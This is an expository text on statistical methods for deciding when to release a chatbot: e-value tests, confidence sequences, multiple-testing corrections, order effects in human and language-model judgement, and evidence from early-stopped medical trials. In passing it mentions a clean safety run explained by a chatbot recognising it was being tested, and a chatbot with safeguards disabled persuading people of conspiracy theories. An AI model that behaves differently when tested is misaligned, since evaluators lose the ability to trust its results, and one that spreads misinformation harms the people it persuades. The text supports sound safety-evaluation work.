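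E-value tests also tend to be more cautious than they need to be. A developer who gives up after 118 prompts passes an unsafe chatbot only 2.7% of the time, because the 5% limit must hold however long testing continues. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for their e-value procedure. Brannath and Fischer explain that the benefit of this caution is that researchers can report an e-value below the threshold, and anyone can later collect more data and multiply that e-value by the new one. For example, a team that stops at 99 clean prompts has an e-value of 12.4, and a second team can continue from there on the same model.

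### Confidence sequences

A pass or fail result doesn't measure how good the chatbot is, so developers may want a range for its failure rate. The method for computing an ordinary 95% confidence interval gives a range that contains the true value 95% of the time at one planned sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

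One way to build a confidence sequence is to run an e-value test for every possible failure rate and keep the rates whose e-values have not yet reached 20. With the alternative still at 0.5%, the upper limit is 3.0% after 118 clean prompts, 2.0% after 200 and 1.5% after 300. The rule of thumb for a single planned test would give 1.0% after 300 clean prompts.

Some confidence sequences are much wider than others. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until it can certify that the rate of unacceptable ones is above or below a limit. It adds a margin to the observed rate after n answers, and with a 5% error rate the margin is

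√(ln(40 · log₂(2n)) / (2n)).

For a limit of 3%, this takes about 3,460 answers without a violation. The formula works for any violation rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most, but it does not make use of how little results vary when failures are rare. The likelihood ratio is far better for safety tests with few failures.

### Which way a correction should point

Researchers who run several tests often make each one stricter to compensate. Whether this protects users depends on what the developer requires a test to show before releasing the model.

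Suppose testers can test an unsafe chatbot on fresh prompts until it passes, with at most three attempts. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.951³, or about 14%, so false reassurance is nearly three times as likely as with one test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. Each attempt can then have at most a 1.67% chance of passing an unsafe chatbot, which requires 135 clean prompts per attempt. This reduces the chance of false reassurance across all three attempts to 4.8%.

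Choosing among several models creates the same problem. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer who replaces an existing model only if a candidate passes a test against it. When all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the permitted limit and the developer could release any that passed, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the test's allowed error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

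Suppose one chatbot must pass five hazard tests before release, each with 99 prompts, covering weapons, hacking and so on. If it is unsafe on weapons, it has a 4.9% chance of passing the weapons test, and the other four tests can only make release less likely. The same reasoning applies to each hazard, so the chance of releasing a chatbot that is unsafe on any of them is at most 4.9%. This bound requires no correction for multiple tests and no assumption that the tests are independent. Statisticians call this the intersection-union argument.

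Good chatbots rarely pass all five tests. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time on every hazard gets five clean batches only 8% of the time. If the developer also applied Bonferroni's correction, each test would need 152 clean prompts, and this chatbot would pass all five about 2% of the time. The correction would be necessary if the developer instead wanted to advertise whichever areas the chatbot passed. Without it, if all five areas were unsafe, there would be a 22% chance of at least one false advertisement.

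The direction reverses when the developer releases the chatbot unless a test raises an alarm. The null hypothesis is then that the chatbot is safe, and Bonferroni's correction protects the developer from false alarms. With a failure rate of 0.5% as the null hypothesis and a 5% limit on false alarms, three failures in 99 prompts raise the alarm. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time does not trigger it 43% of the time. If the developer divides the 5% among five hazards, the alarm requires four failures, and the same chatbot is missed 65% of the time. The three failures in the earlier example would therefore raise the alarm if the developer tested for one hazard, but not if it tested for five.

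Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with more tests. They divided users into 32 groups and made the new model slightly worse than permitted for one of them. A rule that released the model unless a test detected significant harm, with a correction for 32 tests, released it 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a single group. A rule that required evidence of acceptable performance in every group released it 2.6% of the time. No test could be expected to reliably detect harm so close to the limit. But in another calculation, where the decline was four times the permitted size, the first rule still released the model 56% of the time, while the rule that required evidence of acceptable performance released it less than 0.1% of the time.

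Requiring evidence also has a drawback. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public set of images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because the tests were too small to certify any replacement.

### Less severe corrections

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when several models are safe. Sture Holm's method orders the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose three candidate models have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, and α is 0.05. Only the first passes under Bonferroni, which sets a limit of 0.0167 for each. All three pass under Holm, where the limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Both methods keep the chance of certifying any unsafe model at or below 5%.

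Zhang and colleagues describe another option for a developer who can rank the candidates before the final test. The developer tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order does, so the overall error rate stays at 5%. By contrast, a developer who retests until something passes continues after each failure and stops at the first success.

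False discovery rate control is more permissive because it limits the expected share of errors among the models that pass, rather than the chance of making any error. A developer who certifies 100 settings at a 5% false discovery rate should be prepared for about five to be unsafe. That may be reasonable for deciding which settings to examine further, but it is hard to defend for a release. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) discusses both kinds of control for choosing settings such as the threshold of a safety filter. As in the 99-prompt test, its null hypothesis is the unfavourable one, that a setting is unreliable.

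### When the model changes between tests

Because e-values can be multiplied together, a developer might keep one running product while training continues. Suppose checkpoint A refuses 99 prompts, for an e-value of 12.4. After more training, checkpoint B refuses 30, which multiplies the e-value by 2.1. The product is 26.6, which is above 20, and the developer has followed the method's rules.

But the null hypothesis for that product is that both checkpoints fail at least 3% of the time. Rejecting it shows that at least one fails less often than that, but not that B does. Even if B failed 3% of the time, it would have a 40% chance of refusing all 30 prompts, so the evidence about B is weak, and most of the combined evidence came from A. In general, multiplying e-values across checkpoints can show only that at least one checkpoint was safe.

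Work on machines that must keep their risk below a threshold while they operate has a similar limit. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proves that a certified setting had an acceptable risk at some earlier time. It states that the proof does not identify that time or guarantee that the risk is acceptable when the certificate is issued, so its method adds a safety buffer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) obtains a stronger guarantee for language models by assuming that, within each period, a setting that has become safe stays safe. Developers cannot assume this about training, because training can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them.

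The solution is to start again at 1 for each new checkpoint. If the developer will test up to three checkpoints and release any that passes, the threshold should also rise from 20 to 60 to allow for the three chances, so each checkpoint needs 161 clean prompts to pass. A reviewer can still use evidence about earlier checkpoints to set a prior for the last one, but then someone has to defend a judgement about how much the training changed the model.

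### Sequential tests of language models in 2026

Most of the recent work aims to save money, because running a large model on thousands of questions is expensive. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a group sequential design with Pocock's method to records of 206 models that answer questions about images, on 31 benchmarks. The questions came in batches of 100. Stopping once the 95% interval for a model's score had narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. Stopping when further questions barely narrowed the interval saved 44% and lost only 0.13 points of precision.

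Those savings apply to estimating a score to a chosen precision, which is easier than ranking models. Arviv and colleagues compare models in pairs and, for simplicity, do not correct for the number of pairs. With 206 models there are 21,115 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, a 5% error rate would produce about 1,000 false differences. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) addresses this with leaderboards whose stated uncertainty about every model's rank holds at all times, even if someone stops testing because a favourite has moved into first place. It also notes that group sequential designs need looks at the data to be fixed in advance and rely on a bell-curve approximation.

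Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, then ask the questions that should most quickly narrow the confidence sequence for its accuracy. Bad predictions widen the sequence but do not invalidate it. Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules, partly because a rule that rarely selects certain questions must give their answers very large weights. Their method estimates accuracy on a fixed set of questions, whereas a safety test must support a claim about requests nobody has written yet.

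*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and stops when the posterior is narrow enough. Its validity relies on the stopping rule principle and therefore depends on the prior. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses e-values inside a system that keeps generating and checking answers until one seems good enough to give the user. It shows that when every attempt is checked against the same threshold, the overall chance of a false release grows with each attempt, even if the chance on any one attempt is tiny.

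A developer saves less testing when the decision is close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, concludes that comparing two similar models may take almost the full benchmark. Molitor and colleagues often found average savings above 25%, but they studied surveys of people, so their figure is weak evidence about savings for language models.

Drawing separate conclusions about several groups of prompts also takes more data. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for an overall average with a separate one for each group. With nine equally important groups, keeping separate sequences makes the range for the average at least three times as wide, so matching the precision of the single sequence takes at least nine times as much data. A developer who needs only the average should therefore pool the prompts. For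 dangerous requests, however, a good average could hide a high failure rate on weapons, so separate results may be worth the extra data.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Nearly all of these methods assume that each answer provides new information. Suppose a developer writes 24 templates and makes five versions of each, giving 120 prompts, and the chatbot always treats the five versions alike. If it fails on 3% of templates, it has a 48% chance of passing all 24. When it passes, counting each template once gives an e-value of 1.8, because the other four versions add no information. A developer who instead multiplies 120 factors, one per prompt, gets an e-value of 21 and wrongly believes that the chance of false reassurance is at most 5%.

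Real correlations are usually weaker than this. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If N results fall into groups of average size m, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, groups of about 45 questions came from the same rule and ρ was about 0.9. The whole benchmark was worth only about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error on a score of 75% was 7.5 points instead of 1.2. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 recurring prompts. With ρ at only 0.17, they were worth about 1,716, and the reported intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

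Asking a grader the same question again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repeats can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements, where ρ is the correlation between repeated judgements of the same item. When the same person answers repeatedly, Molitor and colleagues count people, not answers, as the units of their sequential test. In a test of a chatbot, the equivalent units are templates.

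### Rare harms

Sequential methods cannot make a small sample informative about a rare event. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 clean prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is one in a thousand. Kaur also compares a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 to one with half that rate, and finds that even 100,000 clean prompts do not halve the odds that the tested model has the higher rate.

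Kaur suggests using attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In an illustrative example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 9, since safe models resist the attack 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. Two independent failures by such teams would give an e-value of 81, well above the threshold of 20. A failure is evidence of safety only because the two success rates differ, so a team that breaks into 90% of all models, safe or unsafe, provides no evidence when it fails.

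Those rates are hard to know. If the attackers actually succeed against only half of unsafe models, the expected value of the factor for an unsafe model is about 4.6 instead of 1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The developer would need to measure the team's success rate on models already known to be unsafe before treating its failed attacks as evidence of safety.

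## Experiments: how order sways the judgement of people and language models

Statistical methods fix in advance how much each result counts, but most release decisions also depend on someone's judgement. To find out whether order affects judgement, experimenters give different people the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If someone conditionalizes, the order doesn't affect their conclusion. When order does have an effect, psychologists call it primacy if earlier evidence has more influence and recency if later evidence does.

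In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read a list of six traits to two groups of students and asked them to describe a person who had those traits. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other heard the list in reverse. The first group tended to describe an able person with some faults, and the second a person whose problems hindered their abilities. Asch thought the early traits changed the meaning of the later ones, so that "critical" sounds like a strength in someone intelligent and a fault in someone envious. If he was right, the two groups did not really receive the same evidence. Lange's defence of Jeffrey's rule makes a similar point.

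### The belief-adjustment model

Later experiments found primacy in some tasks and recency in others. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model to account for both. It treats a person's current belief as an anchor that each new item of evidence moves. If Sₖ is the strength of belief after k items, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ · [s(xₖ) − R].

Here s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks item k supports the hypothesis, R is a reference point and wₖ is a weight. When people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, s runs from −1 to 1 and R is 0. When they estimate a quantity, R is their current belief, so each item pulls the belief part of the way towards itself. The weight depends on the direction of the evidence:

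wₖ = α · Sₖ₋₁ for unfavourable items, and

wₖ = β · (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable ones.

The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure sensitivity to bad and good news respectively. Bad news therefore weakens a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a belief of 0.5, scores a clean batch of prompts at +0.6 and a batch with three failures at −0.6, and has α and β of 1. If the clean batch comes first, belief rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.32. If the failures come first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.68. The gap between the two final beliefs is always the product of α, β and the strengths of the two items, whatever the starting belief. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

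Two favourable items lead to the same final belief in either order, because each multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed factor. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied this to auditors and predicted that order would affect their judgements only when their evidence was mixed.

The recency in this example depends on the reviewer updating after each batch. If people answer only at the end, and the items are few and simple, the model predicts primacy, because people anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for the rest. If the items are complex, it predicts recency, because people cannot hold them all in mind and so update as they go. Over a long series it again predicts primacy, because people pay less attention to later items. A committee that hears a few complicated test reports one at a time should therefore give more weight to the last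 report, while someone who skims a short summary should give more weight to the first item.

### Physicians and card players

In 1998 George Bergus and colleagues gave 315 physicians a written case of a woman who might have a urinary tract infection. Her history and examination pointed towards infection, but her laboratory results pointed away from it. Among physicians who saw the history first, the average estimate of the probability of infection rose from 67% to 78% and then fell to 51%. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell from 68% to 44% and then rose to 59%. Although both groups read the same information, their final estimates differed by 8 percentage points, with each group leaning towards what it had read last.

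The belief-adjustment model fits these results fairly well. If we measure the strength of each kind of evidence from the first step in each group, the formula predicts a gap of 11 points. The averages also show the contrast effect, since the laboratory results divided the odds of infection by about 2.7 when they came first and by about 3.4 when they came second.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also reports a recency effect with mixed evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in perceived value, as the product formula implies. Training designed to help people understand the task did not remove it.

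A more recent experiment fits the model less well. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, recruited four groups of 60 people online and asked them to judge which of two decks their cards came from. In the version with weaker evidence, six of the ten cards in deck A were blue and six of the ten in deck B were orange. Participants drew cards with replacement and gave a probability after each draw. Two blue cards and one orange card should leave the probability of deck A at 60% in any order. The average answer was 9 percentage points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier, but it differed by only 0.2 points depending on whether the orange card came first or second.

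The model predicts a more gradual effect. If each card has a strength of 0.2 after allowing for sensitivity, belief in deck A ends at 0.62, 0.58 or 0.54, depending on whether the orange card comes first, second or third. Moving it from first to second should therefore matter almost as much as moving it from second to third, but it didn't. Sarnoff also found that the effect was temporary. After one more blue card, people who had just seen the orange card were back within about a point of the others.

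Only a quarter to a third of participants showed the effect at all. Their answers were 25 to 57 points lower when the sequence ended with the conflicting card, and many of them ended up favouring the wrong deck. Almost no participant therefore shifted by about the average of 9 points, and a panel of three reviewers could easily include one who overreacts to the latest result and two who do not.

Sarnoff found a different error among participants in general. People became more confident when they had followed a sequence of cards themselves than when the experimenter gave them the same starting probability and then showed them the same card. After four cards ending in a blue one, the difference was about 7 points with weaker evidence and 14 with stronger. A reviewer who has followed every test may likewise end up more confident than a newcomer who gets an accurate summary and the latest result.

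### When the latest result deserves more weight

Favouring the latest cards was a mistake in Sarnoff's experiment because every card came from the same deck and the earlier cards stayed on the screen. Some of the physicians, however, may have assumed that the last information in a case was there because it settled the matter. Outside the laboratory, later evidence is often more informative, since a second team can learn from the first team's mistakes or test a newer checkpoint. Unless an experimenter rules out such assumptions, a participant who favours the last item may be reasoning well from a belief about why it came last.

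Laboratory tasks also differ from the work of a review board. Participants usually judge alone, in minutes, and lose little by being wrong. A board can reread the first report, argue about it and request another test, which might reduce the effect of order. But its members may have defended the early result in public or have a financial interest in the release. An 8-point gap among physicians reading a written case therefore cannot be used to estimate the gap in a real safety review.

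### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The experiments described so far used evidence that remained valid. A 1975 study by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard more closely resembles an early pass that is later withdrawn. They showed participants 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. The experimenter told some participants that they had got 24 right, others 17 and others 10, then revealed that these scores were invented and had been assigned at random.

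This debriefing is an undercutting defeater for the scores, so the groups should then have rated themselves about the same. But people told they had done well still rated their performance and ability higher than people told they had done badly. In a second experiment, observers who watched both the feedback and the debriefing made the same mistake about the person they were watching.

A fuller debriefing, in which the experimenter explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, mostly removed the effect on people's views of themselves. This would be unexpected if the effect came only from distrust of an experimenter who had just admitted to lying.

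A better explanation is that people had found reasons for the score, such as a talent for reading emotions, which the debriefing did not address. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave participants invented case histories linking a taste for risk to success or failure as a firefighter. Participants still believed in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and those who had written an explanation of the link kept more of their belief. In the same way, a developer who has attributed a clean run to a new training method may stay confident in the method after discarding the run, though that confidence now needs other evidence to support it.

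Studies of retracted information show a similar pattern. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a cupboard contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Participants relied less on the withdrawn explanation when they were given a replacement, such as evidence of arson.

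Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), reviews and meta-analyses confirm that even detailed corrections rarely eliminate it. Johnson and Seifert's result suggests that a developer who withdraws a clean run should also explain why it was clean, for example because the chatbot recognised the test.

Corrections can work better than this. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot with its safeguards disabled argued for conspiracy theories and raised people's belief in them. A corrective debriefing then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. This suggests that the debriefing withdrew the chatbot's arguments and also gave people reasons to reject the theories. A developer who has found only that a test was faulty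 can withdraw its result but has no new evidence against the conclusion it supported.

### How language models combine messages

Developers increasingly use language models to grade test answers, so the effect of order on models matters too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law for how a model changes its mind when a message suggests an answer. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y beforehand, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

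p(y) ∝ q(y)¹⁺ᵃ · exp(φ(y)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term φ, which Kawada and Kellis call the tilt, is the push that the message gives to the answer it proposes, and it is zero for every other answer. The exponent 1 + a is the weight the model gives to what it already believed. A Bayesian has a = 0, so the prior counts in full. In nine models doing arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65.

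The advantage of the later message follows from applying the law twice:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^((1 + a)²) · exp((1 + a) · φ₁(y) + φ₂(y)).

When the second message arrives, the first is already part of the model's prior, so the model discounts it with the rest of the prior but gives the second message full weight. Suppose the prior gets a weight of 0.5, and the clean batch and the batch with three failures multiply the odds of "safe" by 12.4 and 0.053 respectively. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian reaches a probability of 0.40 in either order. The model reaches 0.16 if the failures come last and 0.74 if the clean batch comes last.

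Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, but they tested the order effect on only nine of them and only with arithmetic. For each of the nine, they took 300 problems and measured the model's probabilities after one message and after two messages in both orders. The messages proposed answers and came from either a user or a software tool such as a calculator. According to the law, swapping two messages should change the final log odds by *a* times the difference in their strengths.

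All nine models favoured the later message, but by less than predicted. The predicted values of a ranged from −0.47 to −0.91, and the measured values from −0.08 to −0.44. The three Llama models came closest to their predictions, with −0.44 against a predicted −0.47 in the best case. The other six showed less than a third of the predicted effect, and the largest Qwen model showed −0.08 against a predicted −0.91. The example above is therefore closer to an upper limit than to typical behaviour.

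The law also fails when the same tool message is repeated. It implies that the message's effect should keep growing for a while, but most of the models largely ignored the repeats. This is sensible, since a repeated message contains nothing new.

Other predictions held more widely. All nine arithmetic models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they already tended to give it themselves. One Gemma model accepted its own most common mistake 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. A grader that shares the tested model's common mistakes may therefore be especially likely to accept them.

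The closest parallel to belief perseverance comes from logic puzzles that Kawada and Kellis gave to all twelve models. When asked to check a proposed solution that broke the rules, eleven of the models rejected it at least 90% of the time. When the same solution was suggested while they were solving the puzzle, all twelve adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. The models checked solutions in separate conversations, so they did not have their verdicts in context when solving the puzzles. A model that can spot a discredited result may therefore still rely on it.

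Not every experiment finds a recency effect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at four positions among nine neutral items. Four models changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. If every neutral item had triggered the discount in Kawada and Kellis's law, the earliest evidence would have had the least effect. The law may apply only to messages that propose an answer, or to separate turns of a conversation.

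Training can also change how much order matters. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports that the results of models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant did not depend on the order of the evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model without such training, unlike a standard statistical method, could reach different conclusions from the same observations.

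### Models as judges

Graders often compare two answers side by side, for example one from an old checkpoint and one from a new checkpoint. Order then means which answer the grader reads first. This differs from the order in which evidence arrives over time, but it can distort a safety evaluation just as easily.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each with a design from a published paper and a copy containing a deliberate flaw. They showed models each pair in both orders and asked which design was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly about 66% of the time, but it was correct in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its success depended on the order for about 46% of pairs. When a model was correct in only one order, it was often the order that put the sound design first.

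Lucky guessing explains little of this. Another model read Opus 4.6's reasoning in the cases where it was right in only one order, and judged that it had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. So in most of these cases, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in one order but missed or excused it in the other. Claude Opus 5 did much better, choosing correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. These figures overstate how often order would matter on ordinary material, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved easily in both orders.

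Studies of more routine grading also find large effects. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two answers were swapped. They chose whichever answer was shown first, both before and after the swap, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second in 4.2%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 25%, 44% and 76% of 1,120 pairs for three small or inexpensive models.

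*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found much less bias. Across 15,000 rankings of five answers, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. But *PRIMEAPE* points out that individual verdicts can still change when answers are swapped, even if the average bias is small, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Showing answers in random order, as the ranking study did, stops position from favouring one model overall but does not make individual verdicts more stable.

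A developer can instead ask for a verdict on each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. For Opus 4.6 on the tampered designs, this would raise accuracy from 66% to about 80% but leave nearly half the pairs undecided. Swapping the order would not reveal the remaining errors, which are the roughly 11% of pairs for which the model preferred the flawed design both times.

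## Records of medical research: how early successes fared

Psychology experiments measure how people react when a later result contradicts an earlier one. Medical records can show how often such contradictions occur, because researchers have run formal interim analyses of drug trials for decades and often retest promising treatments.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, began with 115 articles published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003, each cited more than 1,000 times. He kept the 49 that reported original data on a treatment or preventive measure, 45 of which claimed that it worked. He then searched for other research on the same questions that was better controlled or had a similar or larger sample.

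| What the other research found | Number of claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit (contradicted) | 7 | 16% |
| A weaker benefit | 7 | 16% |
| A similar benefit (replicated) | 20 | 44% |
| No adequate retest | 11 | 24% |

A benefit counted as weaker if the reduction in risk was at most half the original figure, or if the benefit proved brief or limited to certain settings. Of the 34 claims that researchers retested, 14 (41%) were not fully confirmed.

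A reviewer who is 93% confident in each of many claims should expect at most about 15% of them to fall below even odds later, as we saw earlier. Here, later research contradicted 7 of 34 claims, or 21%. This is only weak evidence that such a reviewer would have been overconfident, because seven or more contradictions would occur about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 15%, and because researchers did not retest a random sample of claims.

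Some of the reversals were complete. A trial with 200 patients suggested that an antibody treatment could almost halve deaths from a type of blood infection, but one with 2,199 patients found slightly more deaths with the treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In other cases the first measurement was sound but did not support the broader conclusion. Inhaled nitric oxide improved oxygen levels in nine patients with lung failure, but five randomised trials found no clinical benefit. The HIV drug zidovudine slowed the disease in the first year, but the benefit had disappeared after 18 months.

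Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 claims from studies that had not assigned treatment at random, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials. In one non-randomised study, women taking hormones after menopause had 44% fewer coronary events than other women. A randomised trial of 16,608 women then found that hormones increased these events by 29%. Randomised trials whose claims were later contradicted or weakened also tended to be smaller, with a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the other randomised trials.

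Ioannidis points out that the later studies are not necessarily right, because they may have enrolled different patients or combined the treatment with others. Being highly cited does not seem to explain the failures either. In a comparison group of less-cited articles from the same journals, 10 of the 30 retested claims were contradicted or weakened, which is not clearly different from the 14 of 34 among the highly cited ones.

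### Trials that stopped early for benefit

Ioannidis's figures combine several causes of failure, including poor design, small samples and bad luck. Trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work allow a more specific test of the theory. In *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005), Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 such trials, which had recruited an average of 63% of their planned patients. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer events (the outcomes a trial counts, such as heart attacks). The median relative risk, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.53, so a typical trial reported that the treatment nearly halved the risk.

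Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 matching trials that had not, covering 63 medical questions. The reviewers who decided which trials were similar enough to compare could not see the results. For each question, Bassler and colleagues divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others, so a ratio below 1 means that the stopped trials reported a larger benefit. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77.

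The ratio depended strongly on the number of events. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for a treatment that reduced risk by 20% in the matched trials.

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks | Reduction in the stopped trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 48% |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 30% |
| All | 0.71 | 43% |

For 39 of the 63 questions, the matched trials together showed no statistically significant benefit. About three-quarters of the stopped trials reported having a formal stopping rule, but after allowing for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that the discrepancy between stopped and matched trials did not differ significantly according to whether the stopped trial had a rule.

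### Why a correct decision can come with a wrong estimate

Group sequential designs limit how often a useless treatment passes. They do not guarantee that the estimate is accurate when a trial stops.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points more than a placebo, and halfway through the trial the estimate has a standard error of 4 points. With two looks at the data, Pocock's design keeps the false positive rate at 5% by requiring a result of at least 2.18 standard errors at each look. The trial can therefore stop halfway only if the estimated reduction is at least 8.7 points, which is 45% too high. About a quarter of such trials will stop there. Their conclusion that the drug works is correct, but their average estimate is 11.1 points, nearly twice the true benefit.

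With four times as many patients, the standard error is 2 points and the threshold falls to 4.4 points, below the true effect. About 79% of trials then stop halfway, with an average estimate of 6.7 points. Bassler and colleagues likewise found less exaggeration in trials that had more events.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, connect the problem with the winner's curse, in which a result chosen because it is the best of several tends to overstate the true value. In a trial with interim looks, the selection is among results at different times, and the data are most likely to cross the stopping threshold when chance has pushed the estimate up.

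### The statisticians' reply

The statisticians Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor objected to the comparison in a 2010 letter to *JAMA*, which had published it. They likened it to a clinical trial in which researchers wait for the results and then move the patients who did well into the treatment group. Trials stop early because their results are good, so a group of stopped trials will look better than the rest even if every trial used a sound procedure. Berry, whose company designs trials that adapt to interim results, has since repeated the criticism on the podcast *In the Interim...*

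The blood pressure example shows what they mean. The three-quarters of trials that continue past the halfway point do so because their early estimates were not high enough to stop. Their final estimates average about 5.2 points, which is below the true 6. Comparing 11.1 with 5.2 therefore exaggerates the error in the stopped trials. But if all the trials are pooled and weighted by their number of patients, the stopped ones count half as much and the average is

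(0.248 × 0.5 × 11.1 + 0.752 × 5.2) / (0.248 × 0.5 + 0.752) ≈ 6.0.

The two errors cancel, apart from rounding. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes therefore warned that leaving stopped trials out of a pooled analysis would bias it.

Replying for the study group, Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori cited their second comparison, which set the stopped trials against all trials pooled, including the stopped ones. That ratio was 0.85, so the stopped trials still reported a larger benefit. They also doubted that real trials balance as neatly as simulated ones, because an apparent success can discourage further trials and unfavourable trials are less likely to be published. If the first blood pressure trial stops at 11.1 points and nobody runs a second, no other result can be pooled with it.

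The study group's reply also weakens the first objection. A trial that nobody would have stopped early has no downward bias, and only 13% of the matched trials reported a stopping rule. Others may have had an unreported one, but the bias in these trials was probably smaller than in the blood pressure example, where every trial could stop early.

The critics are right that these figures do not show that early stopping is a bad procedure. But the study group is also right that a reader who has only one trial that was stopped early should expect later trials to find a smaller benefit, and a much smaller one if the first trial had few events. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, who also wrote to object, accepted that such trials tend to overestimate the benefit. They noted that researchers do not use the available statistical corrections as often as they should.

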